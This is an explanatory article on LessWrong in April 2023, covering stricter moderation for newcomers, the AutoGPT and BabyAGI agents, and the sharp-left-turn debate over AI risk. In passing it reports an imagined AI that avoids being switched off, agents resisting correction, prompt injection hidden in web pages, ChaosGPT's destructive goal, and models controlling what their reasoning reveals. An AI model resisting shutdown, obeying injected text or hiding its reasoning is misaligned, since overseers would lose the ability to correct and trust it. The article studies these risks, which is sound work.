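# LessWrong in April 2023: AutoGPT, arguments about AI doom, and a moderation dispute

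## The wave of newcomers after GPT-4, and the rules it prompted

LessWrong is an internet forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, started it in 2009. His essays on how to think clearly, which members call the Sequences, total more than half a million words and remain the forum's core reading. Much of the early debate about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity took place there. Members tend to state beliefs as probabilities and say what would change their minds. They also treat as settled some questions that most people online still argue about.

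April 2023 was an unusually busy month for the forum. A wave of newcomers arrived to talk about AI. Members debated the first popular agents built on language models (AI systems such as GPT-4, trained first to predict text and then to answer requests). They argued again over whether AI would kill everyone, and the moderators ruled on a long conflict between two prominent members, Duncan Sabien and Said Achmiz. The newcomers came first, and the moderators were still revising the rules for new writers in 2026.

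### Who ran the site

Every post and comment on LessWrong has a score, called karma, that other members raise or lower by voting, and each member has a running total. Members with higher totals cast heavier votes. A separate vote for agreement or disagreement doesn't affect karma. The front page ranks posts by karma and lowers them as they age, so a few early votes can decide whether many people see a newcomer's post.

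The core team handling all this in April 2023 was Ruby, the team lead; Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon; and RobertM, who was responsible for the code. They worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit whose head, Oliver Habryka, had revived the forum some years earlier and had long been its chief moderator. Ruby explained that month how they divided decisions. Ruby had the last word on the site's policies and values. Raemon decided which new users could stay and what to do about anyone who broke the site's norms. Habryka could overrule Ruby only in exceptional circumstances. Ruby also said that LessWrong was not a democracy, and that the team cared most about the views of members who shared its values or contributed most to its goals.

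### The announcement

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. A week later TIME ran an article in which Yudkowsky called for a shutdown instead of a pause. People who had never heard of LessWrong followed links to the site.

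Raemon announced the team's response in the first days of April, in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023). He wrote that many of the new users seemed to come for the discussion of AI without having accepted any particular standards of reasoning. This shift had been going on for years but had become "much more extreme in the past few months". The team cited Google Analytics data showing that traffic had doubled in a year. But the team was worried about what new users wrote, which traffic doesn't measure, so the case for stricter rules rested mostly on what the moderators saw in new submissions. One moderator reported downvoting many more posts than before. The rules were also partly a precaution, because the team was debating internally whether its numbers would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year, and Ruby wanted defences ready before the damage was obvious.

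Two changes were to take effect within a day or so. Users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points to vote, and a new user's comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Raemon compared the site to a university, which has undergraduates as well as professors but does not admit every applicant. He called a newcomer's first post "something like an admissions-essay" and said its first few sentences should make the point clear. He advised against opening with fiction or a long manifesto, and said his own early manifestos had not been very good either.

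### Rate limits

Raemon made the most drastic proposal in a comment on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. He suggested a default rate limit of one comment a day and one post a week. A few upvotes would raise the limit to about three comments a day, and it would be removed somewhere between 5 and 10 karma. Downvotes would tighten it to one comment every three days, then one a week, then one a month. Raemon described that last stage as a kind of ban that still invites the user to try again.

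Raemon reasoned that each comment uses some of its readers' attention, which he valued at roughly a fifth of a karma point. On that estimate, someone who writes a hundred comments and collects 10 karma has used 20 points' worth of attention and given back 10, even if nobody downvoted any of the comments. He admitted that karma was a crude measure and that people voted most generously in threads about community drama.

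Commenters quickly pointed out that an author whose post drew twenty comments would be locked out after answering one of them. Another member suggested that, before building anything, the team apply the rule retrospectively to people who had joined in the previous three or four years and become good contributors, and check that it would almost never have blocked a comment they wrote. If the rule failed this test, the member argued, the team should leave newcomers unlimited and let trusted users vote to slow down particular people. This seems the best suggestion in the thread, because it addresses the main danger of filtering beginners, which is that nobody sees the contributors the filter drives away.

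The team had already been limiting some users by hand. One restricted user wrote a post titled *LW account restricted ok for me but not sure about LessWrong*, and a moderator answered that the current practice was partly an experiment and partly a compromise with the tools available. The software could not yet limit posts and comments separately. If it could, the moderators would most likely have limited only this user's posts.

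### Rejection, and a public list of the rejected

Until then, the moderators had let most weak posts through and downvoted them. Now they planned to reject more, and Ruby set out a scale for deciding how many in notes dated 12 April and published on 20 April.

| Level | The contribution |
|---|---|
| 7 | Comes from the very top researchers |
| 6 | Comes from aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people |
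| 5 | Seems new and interesting |
| 4 | Goes beyond beginners' questions |
| 3 | Does not seem very wrong or confused |
| 2 | Is mostly well enough written, or at least earnest |
| 1 | Comes from a human |
| 0 | Is spam |

The site had been accepting anything at level 2 or above. Ruby proposed a bar between 2.5 and 4, to rise or fall with the number of arrivals. The argument is that a moderator of fixed skill can be stricter and reject some good posts, or more lenient and admit some bad ones, but cannot avoid both mistakes. Suppose one weak post in ten gets past the moderators. With ten weak submissions a day, the regulars have one to deal with. With a hundred, the same number of regulars have ten, so the bar should be stricter when more people arrive. The logic holds, but it has the awkward result that whether a post gets in depends partly on how many other people signed up that month.

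Ruby considered leaving moderation to votes, but disliked the idea because a post at minus 20 has already wasted the time of everyone who voted on it. Separate sections for better and worse material had gone badly on the old LessWrong. The remaining option gave a few moderators a good deal of power, and Ruby was not comfortable holding it without some check. That would be a public page of rejected posts and comments, usually with a reason attached, where anyone could look for mistakes. The drawback for writers was that their rejections would be public.

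The page did not exist when the team first promised it, and one member who followed the link in the draft explanation for rejected users got an error message. Raemon tried a makeshift version for five minutes and gave up. The team later built the page. By January 2025, the staff of the EA Forum, a neighbouring site for the effective altruism movement, were asking in *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) whether to adopt LessWrong's rejection feature too.

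### The bar for beginners on AI

Posts about AI faced the closest scrutiny because there were so many. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* included a short reading list for would-be authors and two standard ideas they were expected to know. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Raemon recommended that anyone whose post had fallen short spend about sixteen hours reading and four hours thinking about one sub-question before writing again. He was content to lose people who seemed confused and would not put in the twenty hours.

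Raemon also drafted answers to the mistakes he kept seeing. Some newcomers proposed an AI that does nothing, which he called "a very expensive rock", since other people would still build AIs that do things. Some proposed giving an AI an instruction that sounds helpful in English, without explaining how to make the AI follow it even approximately. Others had come to the site since the TIME article to call its members a doomsday cult. Raemon thought this was a reasonable first reaction from an outsider, but the site had heard it many times, and he wanted critics to address the specific arguments.

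Several members worried that such a filter would also keep out good criticism. One distinguished repeating an old objection, such as the idea that people could just unplug a dangerous computer, from challenging a basic assumption with a new argument, and asked for a clear statement in the rules that the second was welcome. A moderator replied that first-time posters need to show some sign of knowing the standard arguments, or readers have no reason to expect a new one. Portia, a member who also worked in academia, wrote that LessWrong complained when universities ignored it for lacking credentials, but was now doing the same to outsiders, many of whom knew relevant things that the regulars did not. She added that academics at least kept their knowledge in better order, while LessWrong's material was long, scattered and often out of date. The answer she got was that explaining the basics is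 manageable while newcomers are few. That is a fair reply about workload, but it does not address her point about lost expertise.

Others wanted to change what newcomers would have to learn. Some proposed a quiz, and some proposed Sabien's guidelines, "Basics of Rationalist Discourse", as a common standard. The proposal to use the guidelines started a separate dispute. LessWrong's guide for new users eventually listed them as a reflection of the site's culture, not as official rules.

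### What the newcomers wanted

A fairly new member told Ruby that getting downvotes and criticism on a first post had been jarring. They would have preferred an outright rejection, ideally with some friendly advice, to being slowly downvoted. This fits the moderators' plan. Beginners can learn what went wrong from a rejection that gives a reason, but they have to guess from a low score, which also stays on the post. However, someone has to write the reason, and the team warned in its draft explanation for rejected users that it would not have time for much correspondence.

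Beginners also needed somewhere to ask questions. The monthly *Open & Welcome Thread* (2023) invited new people to introduce themselves and share remarks too small for their own post. A regular thread on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work, welcomed basic questions. Ruby had leaned towards refusing all beginners' material on AI, then decided that a complete ban felt wrong. Moderators began sending beginners' AI questions to the threads, where members who enjoyed answering them could do so and others could ignore them.

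One commenter under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* wanted to go further and give newcomers their own lightly moderated space, with the best posts promoted to the main site. Another pointed to a baseball forum, Sons of Sam Horn, that had used a "Sandbox" this way. The objection was that universities pay people to grade beginners' work and LessWrong had no such supply of mentors. The same commenter thought groups of newcomers could still teach one another fairly well, as the site's first members had done.

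### A year of limits

The automatic rate limits arrived later in 2023, after the April spike had subsided, and were milder than Raemon's first idea. Under the rules in force in January 2025, users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. Users with negative karma could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks.

Most complaints concerned a further set of limits for established members, based on the karma of a person's last twenty posts and comments. At minus 5, with at least four different people downvoting, the cap was one comment a day; at minus 15 it was one every three days. For a member who wrote rarely, twenty comments went back several months, so a rule meant to cool heated exchanges penalized them for old ones. A frequent commenter will usually have collected four downvoters already, so one strong downvote from an opponent in an argument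 can be enough to trigger a limit. A moderator agreed that the four-downvoter safeguard did not work well. The team later confined these escalating limits to people whose total karma was negative.

In April 2024 the moderators manually rate-limited a group of members, and one of them, Gerald Monroe, complained in public. Habryka defended the decision, saying he considered only a person's effect on the site, not how hard they were trying. He thought long-standing members were owed an explanation but new ones mostly weren't. After many hundreds of hours of giving individual feedback, he had concluded that it rarely helped after the first attempt or two. He said the site used something closer to case law than fixed laws, because people push right up against any bright line. Monroe answered that nobody had told him his contributions were falling short. Habryka quoted a message the team had sent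 Monroe, which included the words "the rate limit is your warning". Monroe said he had not understood it that way.

Someone then asked whether the limits had improved anything measurable. The team had not written up any results, and a moderator guessed that the effect had been fairly small, since the automatic limits were loose. The moderators saw a clearer benefit in their own work. For years they had dealt with a growing number of borderline users for whom a ban would have been too harsh, and they had usually left them alone. Now they could restrict these users and reverse the decision without an argument. People had only impressions of whether discussions had improved for readers and how many useful contributors had given up.

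### Machine-written text

Pasted chatbot output was a minor issue in April 2023, but two years later it had become one of the moderators' main problems. On 12 April a member assumed that LessWrong was probably the wrong place for it and asked where else it might belong. Ruby's scale mentioned human authorship only near the bottom, one step above spam.

In 2025 LessWrong published a *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (LLM stands for large language model). Authors could use AI for research and writing, but they had to add significant value and vouch for every statement. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could also put labelled AI text in a section that readers had to click to open. The policy also included instructions for AI agents. An agent needed a human collaborator who stood behind the work,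 unless it had little-known information and good reason to believe that publishing that information would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

By March 2026 the team had concluded that its policy was failing in practice. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the clause about style had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently on existing users". The new policy requires authors to put AI text in a marked block that names the model. AI text includes anything a model wrote, even if a person later edited it, and anything a person wrote that a model substantially revised. The rule exempts code, text that a model only lightly edited, and ideas that an author found with a model's help but put into their own words. Software now checks the text outside these blocks, for established members as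 well as newcomers, and automatically rejects posts that score too high for AI writing.

The moderators' justification had also shifted, from concern about weak arguments in 2023 to a defense in 2026 of the idea that a post is testimony. A reader who asks an author "why are you so sure of this?" expects the author to have held the belief before publishing it. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may realize on rereading that they were never that sure. This argument would still hold if models came to write better than most members, whereas the earlier complaint about quality would not.

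A hard case came up in the comments. Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, dictates rough drafts, has Google's Gemini turn them into prose in his own style, and edits the result. Read literally, the rules seemed to require that several of his popular posts go in a block that many readers would skip. Habryka and a colleague said the posts were fine, and the site's detector had scored all four that he listed at zero. Nanda proposed that authors simply declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. Habryka did not trust people to judge that correctly. He said experienced members with high karma had also been getting it wrong, though less often than new members.

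The rule still affected newcomers first. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member described preparing to take part by reading the moderators' notes on rejected posts, and being surprised at how many were rejected on suspicion of AI writing. One commenter reassured the new member that in practice the moderators cared about low-effort work, and nobody minded skilful use of AI. Another reader thought the new policy was about to end that tolerance.

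## AutoGPT and the first debate about language-model agents

While the moderators were dealing with the newcomers, the forum also began arguing about a new kind of program. GPT-4 produces text when a person types a request, then waits for the next one. In the last days of March 2023, two people released programs that wrote these requests automatically. Programmers call this kind of software a scaffold. It is ordinary code around a language model that gives the model memory, tools and a loop in which to act. A language-model agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps inside a scaffold.

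Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, described his design on 28 March and then released a cut-down version called BabyAGI. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, created the other program, Auto-GPT, and his company, Significant Gravitas, put it online on 30 March, according to IT World Canada. Within weeks Auto-GPT was the most popular project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

### How the agents worked

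BabyAGI was the simpler of the two, with 105 lines of code. The user typed a goal in English and a first task. The program sent the task and the goal to OpenAI's model, along with any relevant earlier results. It saved the answer in a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that software can later find passages with a similar meaning. In a second request, the program asked the model what new tasks followed from the answer, and in a third, it asked the model to put the whole task list in order of priority. It then took the top task and repeated the process until someone stopped it.

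Suppose the goal is a report on the market for waterproof shoes. The model might list three tasks: find the main brands, compare their prices and draft the report. If the first search turns up an unfamiliar brand, the model can add a task to look into it and move that task ahead of the draft. The model makes every decision about what to do next, while the scaffold only passes text back and forth.

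Auto-GPT worked in much the same way but could do more. *DANA* (2024), a paper on making agents more reliable, describes the program as splitting any task it could not finish at once into smaller ones. It could also search Google, handle files, and write and run code. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* page on GitHub described it as a program that "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to achieve whatever goal the user set.

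Press reports made the agents sound more capable than they were. Fortune (2023) told readers in mid-April that they could use BabyAGI to create and run a content marketing business. But BabyAGI's short public script carried out tasks only by prompting the language model for more text.

### Why they stalled

In *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, posted to LessWrong on 12 April, Beren Millidge (2023) compared the new systems to a computer. The model is the processor, the text it can take in at one time is the working memory, the vector database is the disk, and the scaffold's code is the program. By this comparison GPT-4, which could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), had roughly the memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. It performed about one operation a second, counting each hundred tokens written as one operation.

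The comparison is limited because language models are less reliable than processors. A processor gives the same correct result every time, so programmers can chain millions of operations together. A language model asked to summarize a page may give a different summary on each attempt, and some may be bad. Millidge concluded that individual steps had to become much more reliable before anyone could build long programs out of them.

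If an agent completes each step of a task with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and cannot recover from a mistake, then it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps |

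An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time fails nearly two out of three 20-step tasks. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% makes the longest task it can feasibly do about five times as long.

Real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes. If a checker caught every mistake and allowed one retry per step, the 95% agent would finish 20 steps about 95% of the time. Auto-GPT did check its work and often tried something new after a failure, but it used the same fallible model to do the checking. If the model judged a finished task to be unfinished, the agent would repeat it and could end up in a loop.

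Loops were among the most common complaints, and LessWrong's writers expected them to go away quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought they were easy to fix. Seth Herd, a researcher who had studied the brain for some twenty years, suggested having the scaffold ask the model whether the recent past seemed repetitive. In October 2024, *DANA* still described Auto-GPT as often getting stuck in loops, and as useful mainly for jobs slightly too tedious for a person but not too complicated. An earlier paper, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023), had also suggested that a scaffold alone was not enough. It tested agents of this type in a simulated online shop and on simulated household tasks, and their results improved significantly when a second model, trained on examples of the task, offered suggestions.

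### Herd's hopes and fears

Herd (2023) thought the programs mattered despite all this. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, he argued that scaffolds would greatly increase a model's effective intelligence. He admitted existing scaffolds were limited and error-prone, but their makers had built them in days. He expected an internet full of bots "thinking" up and doing things within a year.

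He explained his reasons more fully on 18 April, in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). People using an ordinary chatbot keep the goal in mind, judge each answer and decide whether to try again. Psychologists call this executive function, and Auto-GPT moved some of it into software. Its database also provided a rough version of episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. Herd expected improvements in either to help the other. An agent that failed to order a hairbrush, for example, could work out which part of the task was difficult and then look up how it had handled similar websites. Since nobody needed to train a new model to try such ideas, individuals and small businesses could contribute.

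Herd found this frightening because anyone would be able to run an agent for any purpose. He thought that preventing disaster might eventually require global monitoring strong enough to break all encryption. But he thought that parts of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, might be easier than most people on the forum believed. The new agents took their goals in English and did much of their reasoning in English, so a user could include ethical goals and read how the agent weighed them. Herd's best argument for this approach was that it could be applied to agents people were going to build anyway. Most other alignment proposals needed companies to train models differently, and it was unclear who would pay for that.

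He listed several ways it could fail. The goal itself might be bad. For example, an agent told to reduce suffering in the universe might conclude that the best universe has no people in it. The agent might also misread a good goal or lose track of it among its own subtasks, and if it kept learning, its behaviour would drift. Telling it never to change its goals could make it resist correction, as Herd noted in a footnote. Its written reasoning would soon be too long for anyone to read, and might not match what was going on inside the model.

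In a comment on Mowshowitz's post *On AutoGPT*, Herd went further and called these bots "inherently easy to align", at least on the surface. He said a user could tell one to make money selling shoes and also make the world a better place, and it would try to do both. Another commenter objected that this good behaviour came from OpenAI's expensive training, which someone with access to a model's weights could undo. Herd agreed that the training helped a lot, but said his point was mainly about what users could write into the goals.

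Two commenters then ran a small test of whether an agent might misread its instructions. They described an AI assistant that ends cancer by killing everything on Earth, and asked a model whether the assistant had satisfied the user's request. The first commenter counted two of GPT-3's four answers as technically yes. The GPT-4 version of ChatGPT answered all four times that the user had presumably not meant this, though it mostly agreed that the assistant had technically ended cancer. Eight answers are very few, and the first commenter had not decided in advance when to stop. Still, the question was well chosen, because an agent like Auto-GPT would use the same kind of judgement to approve or reject its own plans.

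*Should AutoGPT update us towards researching IDA?* (2023), posted on 12 April, asked whether Auto-GPT's progress should make an older proposal, Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), more central to alignment research. In IDA, many copies of a trusted model work on parts of a problem under supervision, developers train a new model to imitate the group's answers, and the process repeats. The hope is that each model is more capable than the last and just as trustworthy. Auto-GPT also split problems into parts. One reply was that Auto-GPT showed only that GPT-4 could do many tasks well, and that whether human values survive repeated rounds of amplification is a separate question. That seems right, especially since Auto-GPT did no training between rounds and so never tested the step where values might get lost.

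### The case for building weak agents early

In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz (2023) wrote that the program had so far accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then conceded that this wasn't quite fair. He said some people found it useful for market research, but otherwise it went off task and left things half-finished. In his view, GPT-4 could match most of the reported successes with a little more prompting. He was struck by how few users were showing off results.

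Mowshowitz was nevertheless glad that people were building agents. They had started turning GPT-4 into one almost as soon as they could, and he saw no way to stop them, though the safest plan might have been to keep AI systems as tools that answer questions and have no goals of their own. He argued that if everyone waited, someone would eventually put a scaffold around a far stronger model, and people would have to deal with a highly capable agent before they had any experience with weaker ones. He called this an "agent overhang". Building agents early would let people find and correct problems while they were small.

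Mowshowitz also expected some users to give agents terrible instructions on purpose. Somebody had already created ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT instructed to destroy humanity and cause chaos. It was far too weak to succeed, but he thought it partly answered the question of why an AI would ever want to destroy humanity.

The argument depends on people acting on the warnings they get, and Mowshowitz himself doubted that they would. He predicted that testers examining a GPT-5-level model would find things that everyone had previously called unacceptable, and that the company would add some safeguards, redefine what was unacceptable and release it anyway. He suggested that people say in advance what would worry them, such as an agent that could make money on its own without a low ceiling on its profits. Another objection is that early tinkering speeds up the arrival of strong agents. One member,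 commenting on a more alarmed post, *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, complained that such systems were appearing before anyone had done enough alignment research on them.

Mowshowitz expected agents to remain "severely limited" in the short term and to work best on narrow tasks with familiar steps. He guessed that they would start to matter economically with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year. He also warned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Millidge's comparison helps explain the danger. A model receives its instructions and any other text as one stream, with no firm boundary between them.

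### Constantin's doubts

Sarah Constantin did not believe that systems like Auto-GPT were on the way to becoming dangerous agents. In *Why I am not an AI doomer* (2023), which members discussed on LessWrong, she accepted that a powerful AI with its own goals would threaten humanity and might be impossible to stop. But she did not expect anyone to build one in the 2020s, and thought it unlikely in the 2030s.

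She thought such an AI would need two things that nobody was close to creating. The first was a causal model. To pursue a goal, an agent has to work out what would happen if it acted differently, which it can't do just by knowing which things usually occur together. The second was a goal that stays the same when the agent's way of describing the world changes. A chess engine trained on one format for the board generally can't play in another, whereas a person who wants to win will still want to win with an unfamiliar set of pieces.

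Commenters disputed both points. One said that connecting a chess engine to a system that reads images is easy; another answered that the result would be two programs joined by a programmer, not one program that had adapted. A third argued that AI systems could learn about cause and effect in video games, where they can act and observe the results. A fourth thought she had conceded the wrong half of the argument, because anyone who believes alignment is extremely hard should be worried even if dangerous AI is decades away.

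Mowshowitz praised the essay but was not convinced. He did not see how a system could have a working model of the world without causality in it, so he expected causal understanding to improve as models did. He agreed that Auto-GPT lacked robust goals and that this might be a fatal weakness, but he thought scaffolds could supply goals as robust as a human's after years of work by "the whole internet". He was most confident in rejecting her claim that there was little financial incentive to solve these problems, since a reliable agent would be enormously valuable.

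### What happened to the forecasts

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since measured some of this. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which its predicted success rate is 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs, not how long the agent runs. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes, and so is that of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released a year later. Herd's year therefore passed with almost no improvement on this measure, and Mowshowitz's short-term pessimism was closer to the truth.

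In a later comment on his April post, Herd gave two main reasons why progress had been slower than he expected. Models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, because ordinary text contains few examples of people writing down all their steps. Companies had to train models specifically to reason, as OpenAI did with o1. Agents were also unexpectedly bad at reading web pages, because the code of many pages is messy. Developers spent a lot of time working around failures until models could look at the page as an image. Both solutions came mainly from better models, not from the cleverer scaffolds that Herd had emphasized in 2023.

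Progress then became very fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

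These numbers need some care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Everyday work is also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own internal work and found that the estimates were 33 times too long for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

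The pattern of failures is more complicated than the calculation about 20-step tasks suggests. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from random slips, far more tasks would have had mixed results, so many failures must come from particular things the model can't do.

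Judgement seems to be one of the models' weak points. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check this way.

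These results give Constantin some support, but the rest of the evidence is against her. Agents now pursue goals through long software projects, and companies have invested heavily in making them do so, as Mowshowitz expected. His hope that agents would become capable gradually has also held up fairly well, since agents that can do a week's work arrived more than three years after Auto-GPT.

Herd's prediction about alignment is harder to judge. In his later comment he was not sure that agents had changed the field, and he thought too few people were working on the problems specific to them. He now thought their biggest advantage was that companies train language models to follow instructions as the user meant them. The case for readable reasoning has weakened. In June 2023, *Scaffolded LLMs: Less Obvious Concerns* (2023) already argued that optimism about agents using natural language might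 be premature. Researchers have since found that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that these models have some control over what their written reasoning reveals.

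## The arguments over whether AI would kill everyone

Auto-GPT was too weak to endanger anyone, but many forum members expected far more capable systems to follow, and some expected those systems to kill everyone. Much of the argument in April 2023 was about one way this might happen, called the sharp left turn.

### Soares's warning

The phrase comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares guessed that some team would eventually build an AI whose abilities spread far beyond its training, until it knew enough physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world. He guessed that the methods that had kept it obedient would stop working at the same moment. He imagined a company that trains an AI in video games to follow instructions and to let people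 switch it off. The company decides that alignment was easy, but then the AI becomes much more capable and starts trying to avoid being switched off.

Soares's main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more copies of their genes, and people evolved hunger and sexual desire because these usually helped them do so. Humans later became clever enough to understand reproduction, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. They also reached the Moon, although natural selection had never favoured skill at rocket engineering.

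He thought abilities would generalise further than good behaviour because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. False beliefs lead a system to make bad predictions whatever its goals are, so training tends to correct those beliefs. Nothing comparable pushes a system towards the goals its makers intended. Instrumental convergence would also give a capable system a reason to stay switched on.

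Soares expected AI systems to do better and better on tests of alignment before the turn. He admitted this was inconvenient, because good results would not reassure him and sceptics would probably remain sceptical until too late. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without a turn, but he couldn't say in advance which levels. Much of the argument therefore depends on the analogy with evolution.

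### Pope's explanation of the human leap

On 11 April, Quintin Pope (2023) argued against the analogy with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He agreed that human abilities had leapt ahead, but thought the leap had a specific cause that AI developers would not reproduce.

Pope begins his argument, under the heading *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, with the difference in speed between evolution and learning. Evolution makes one small change to a species' genes per generation, while a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In most species, he argued, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and the next generation starts again with slightly different genes.

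Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives it, dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 still leaves culture advancing about 100,000 times as fast as genes. (This treats one update in a brain as worth at least one step of evolution, which Pope thought was probably an underestimate.) On this account, brains didn't need to improve suddenly, because they had always learned quickly and people had now begun to pass on what they learned.

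AI developers don't throw learning away like this. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run, and the results stay in the model. They usually train the next model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power that perfect reuse of the old work would speed things up only modestly. So AI has no billionfold reserve of wasted learning to release.

For the human leap to happen again by the same mechanism, Pope wrote, a developer would have to do three things:

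- deliberately create an inner learning process whose objective makes no mention of human values;
- give it roughly a billion times more optimisation power than the outer process that shapes it;
- let it run without supervision or limits.

He compared this to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps. The cars would explode, but other carmakers would learn almost nothing from it about their own designs.

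Pope gave a similar answer to the point about condoms. Soares worries that an AI will behave well in training and then badly in new situations. Pope argued that ancient and modern people are separate training runs, since each person learns afresh from different experiences, rather than the same people in a new situation.

He still thought AI might advance very quickly if AI systems started doing AI research or collecting their own training data, for example by running rapid biology experiments. He considered the second riskier because a model's values depend more on its data than on its design. But he expected both to bring smaller jumps than culture had, and to allow researchers to run experiments along the way. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capability, and predicted that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques.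 He made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. He hadn't tested the 88 pairings, but he urged others to.

The post won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, for work that might change its views on AI. The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

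### Did only humans keep what they learned?

The prize led Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, to write a rebuttal, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (Kulveit, 2023), in which he called Pope's version of evolutionary history something between "speculative" and "wrong". Many animals pass on useful information without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the animal makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same one, which suggests considerable capacity for imitation. If keeping learned knowledge brought such an enormous advantage, and many species could do it, it is odd that only one made such rapid progress.

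Kulveit suggested that fire, language or better cooperation might have mattered more to human progress than the amount of information parents could pass on, which may not have been what held humans back. Once culture existed, ideas could compete, spread across many brains and outlive them, so culture became a second, faster kind of evolution. He imagined a world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits gains a large advantage. People there could have had enough memory for the string for ages before anyone came across it, and progress would jump when someone did.

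One commenter replied that animals' methods can't carry general knowledge about the world, because that takes symbolic language. Another pointed out that Neanderthals' stone tools barely changed in half a million years. Kulveit told the first that language was exactly the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly. His objection weakens Pope's argument considerably, since Pope needs to know what caused the human leap before he can rule the same cause out for AI. But it gives Soares little support, because the human leap can't show that AI will make a similar one if nobody knows why it happened. Kulveit was also sceptical of strong conclusions that AI would.

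### How much the analogy can show

Mowshowitz disputed the logic instead. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (Mowshowitz, 2023), he asked readers to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argued that this would surely make a sharp left turn in AI seem less likely, so the actual history must make one at least somewhat more likely.

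In his reply, Pope compared how likely the human leap was with and without some general feature of learning systems that causes sudden leaps. Soares thought the leap was very likely with such a feature and very unlikely without one, which would make it strong evidence for the feature. Pope thought the leap was almost certain either way, because the loss of learning at death was enough to explain it, so it didn't favour either possibility.

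Both men have a point. Suppose someone at first gives *G* a 20% chance, and thinks the human leap was certain if *G* is true and 80% likely if it is false. Learning of the leap should raise their estimate to about 24%. "No evidence" is therefore too strong, unless the leap was equally likely whether or not *G* is true. But the evidence is weak if Pope's explanation is mostly right, and stronger if Kulveit is right that the explanation is shaky.

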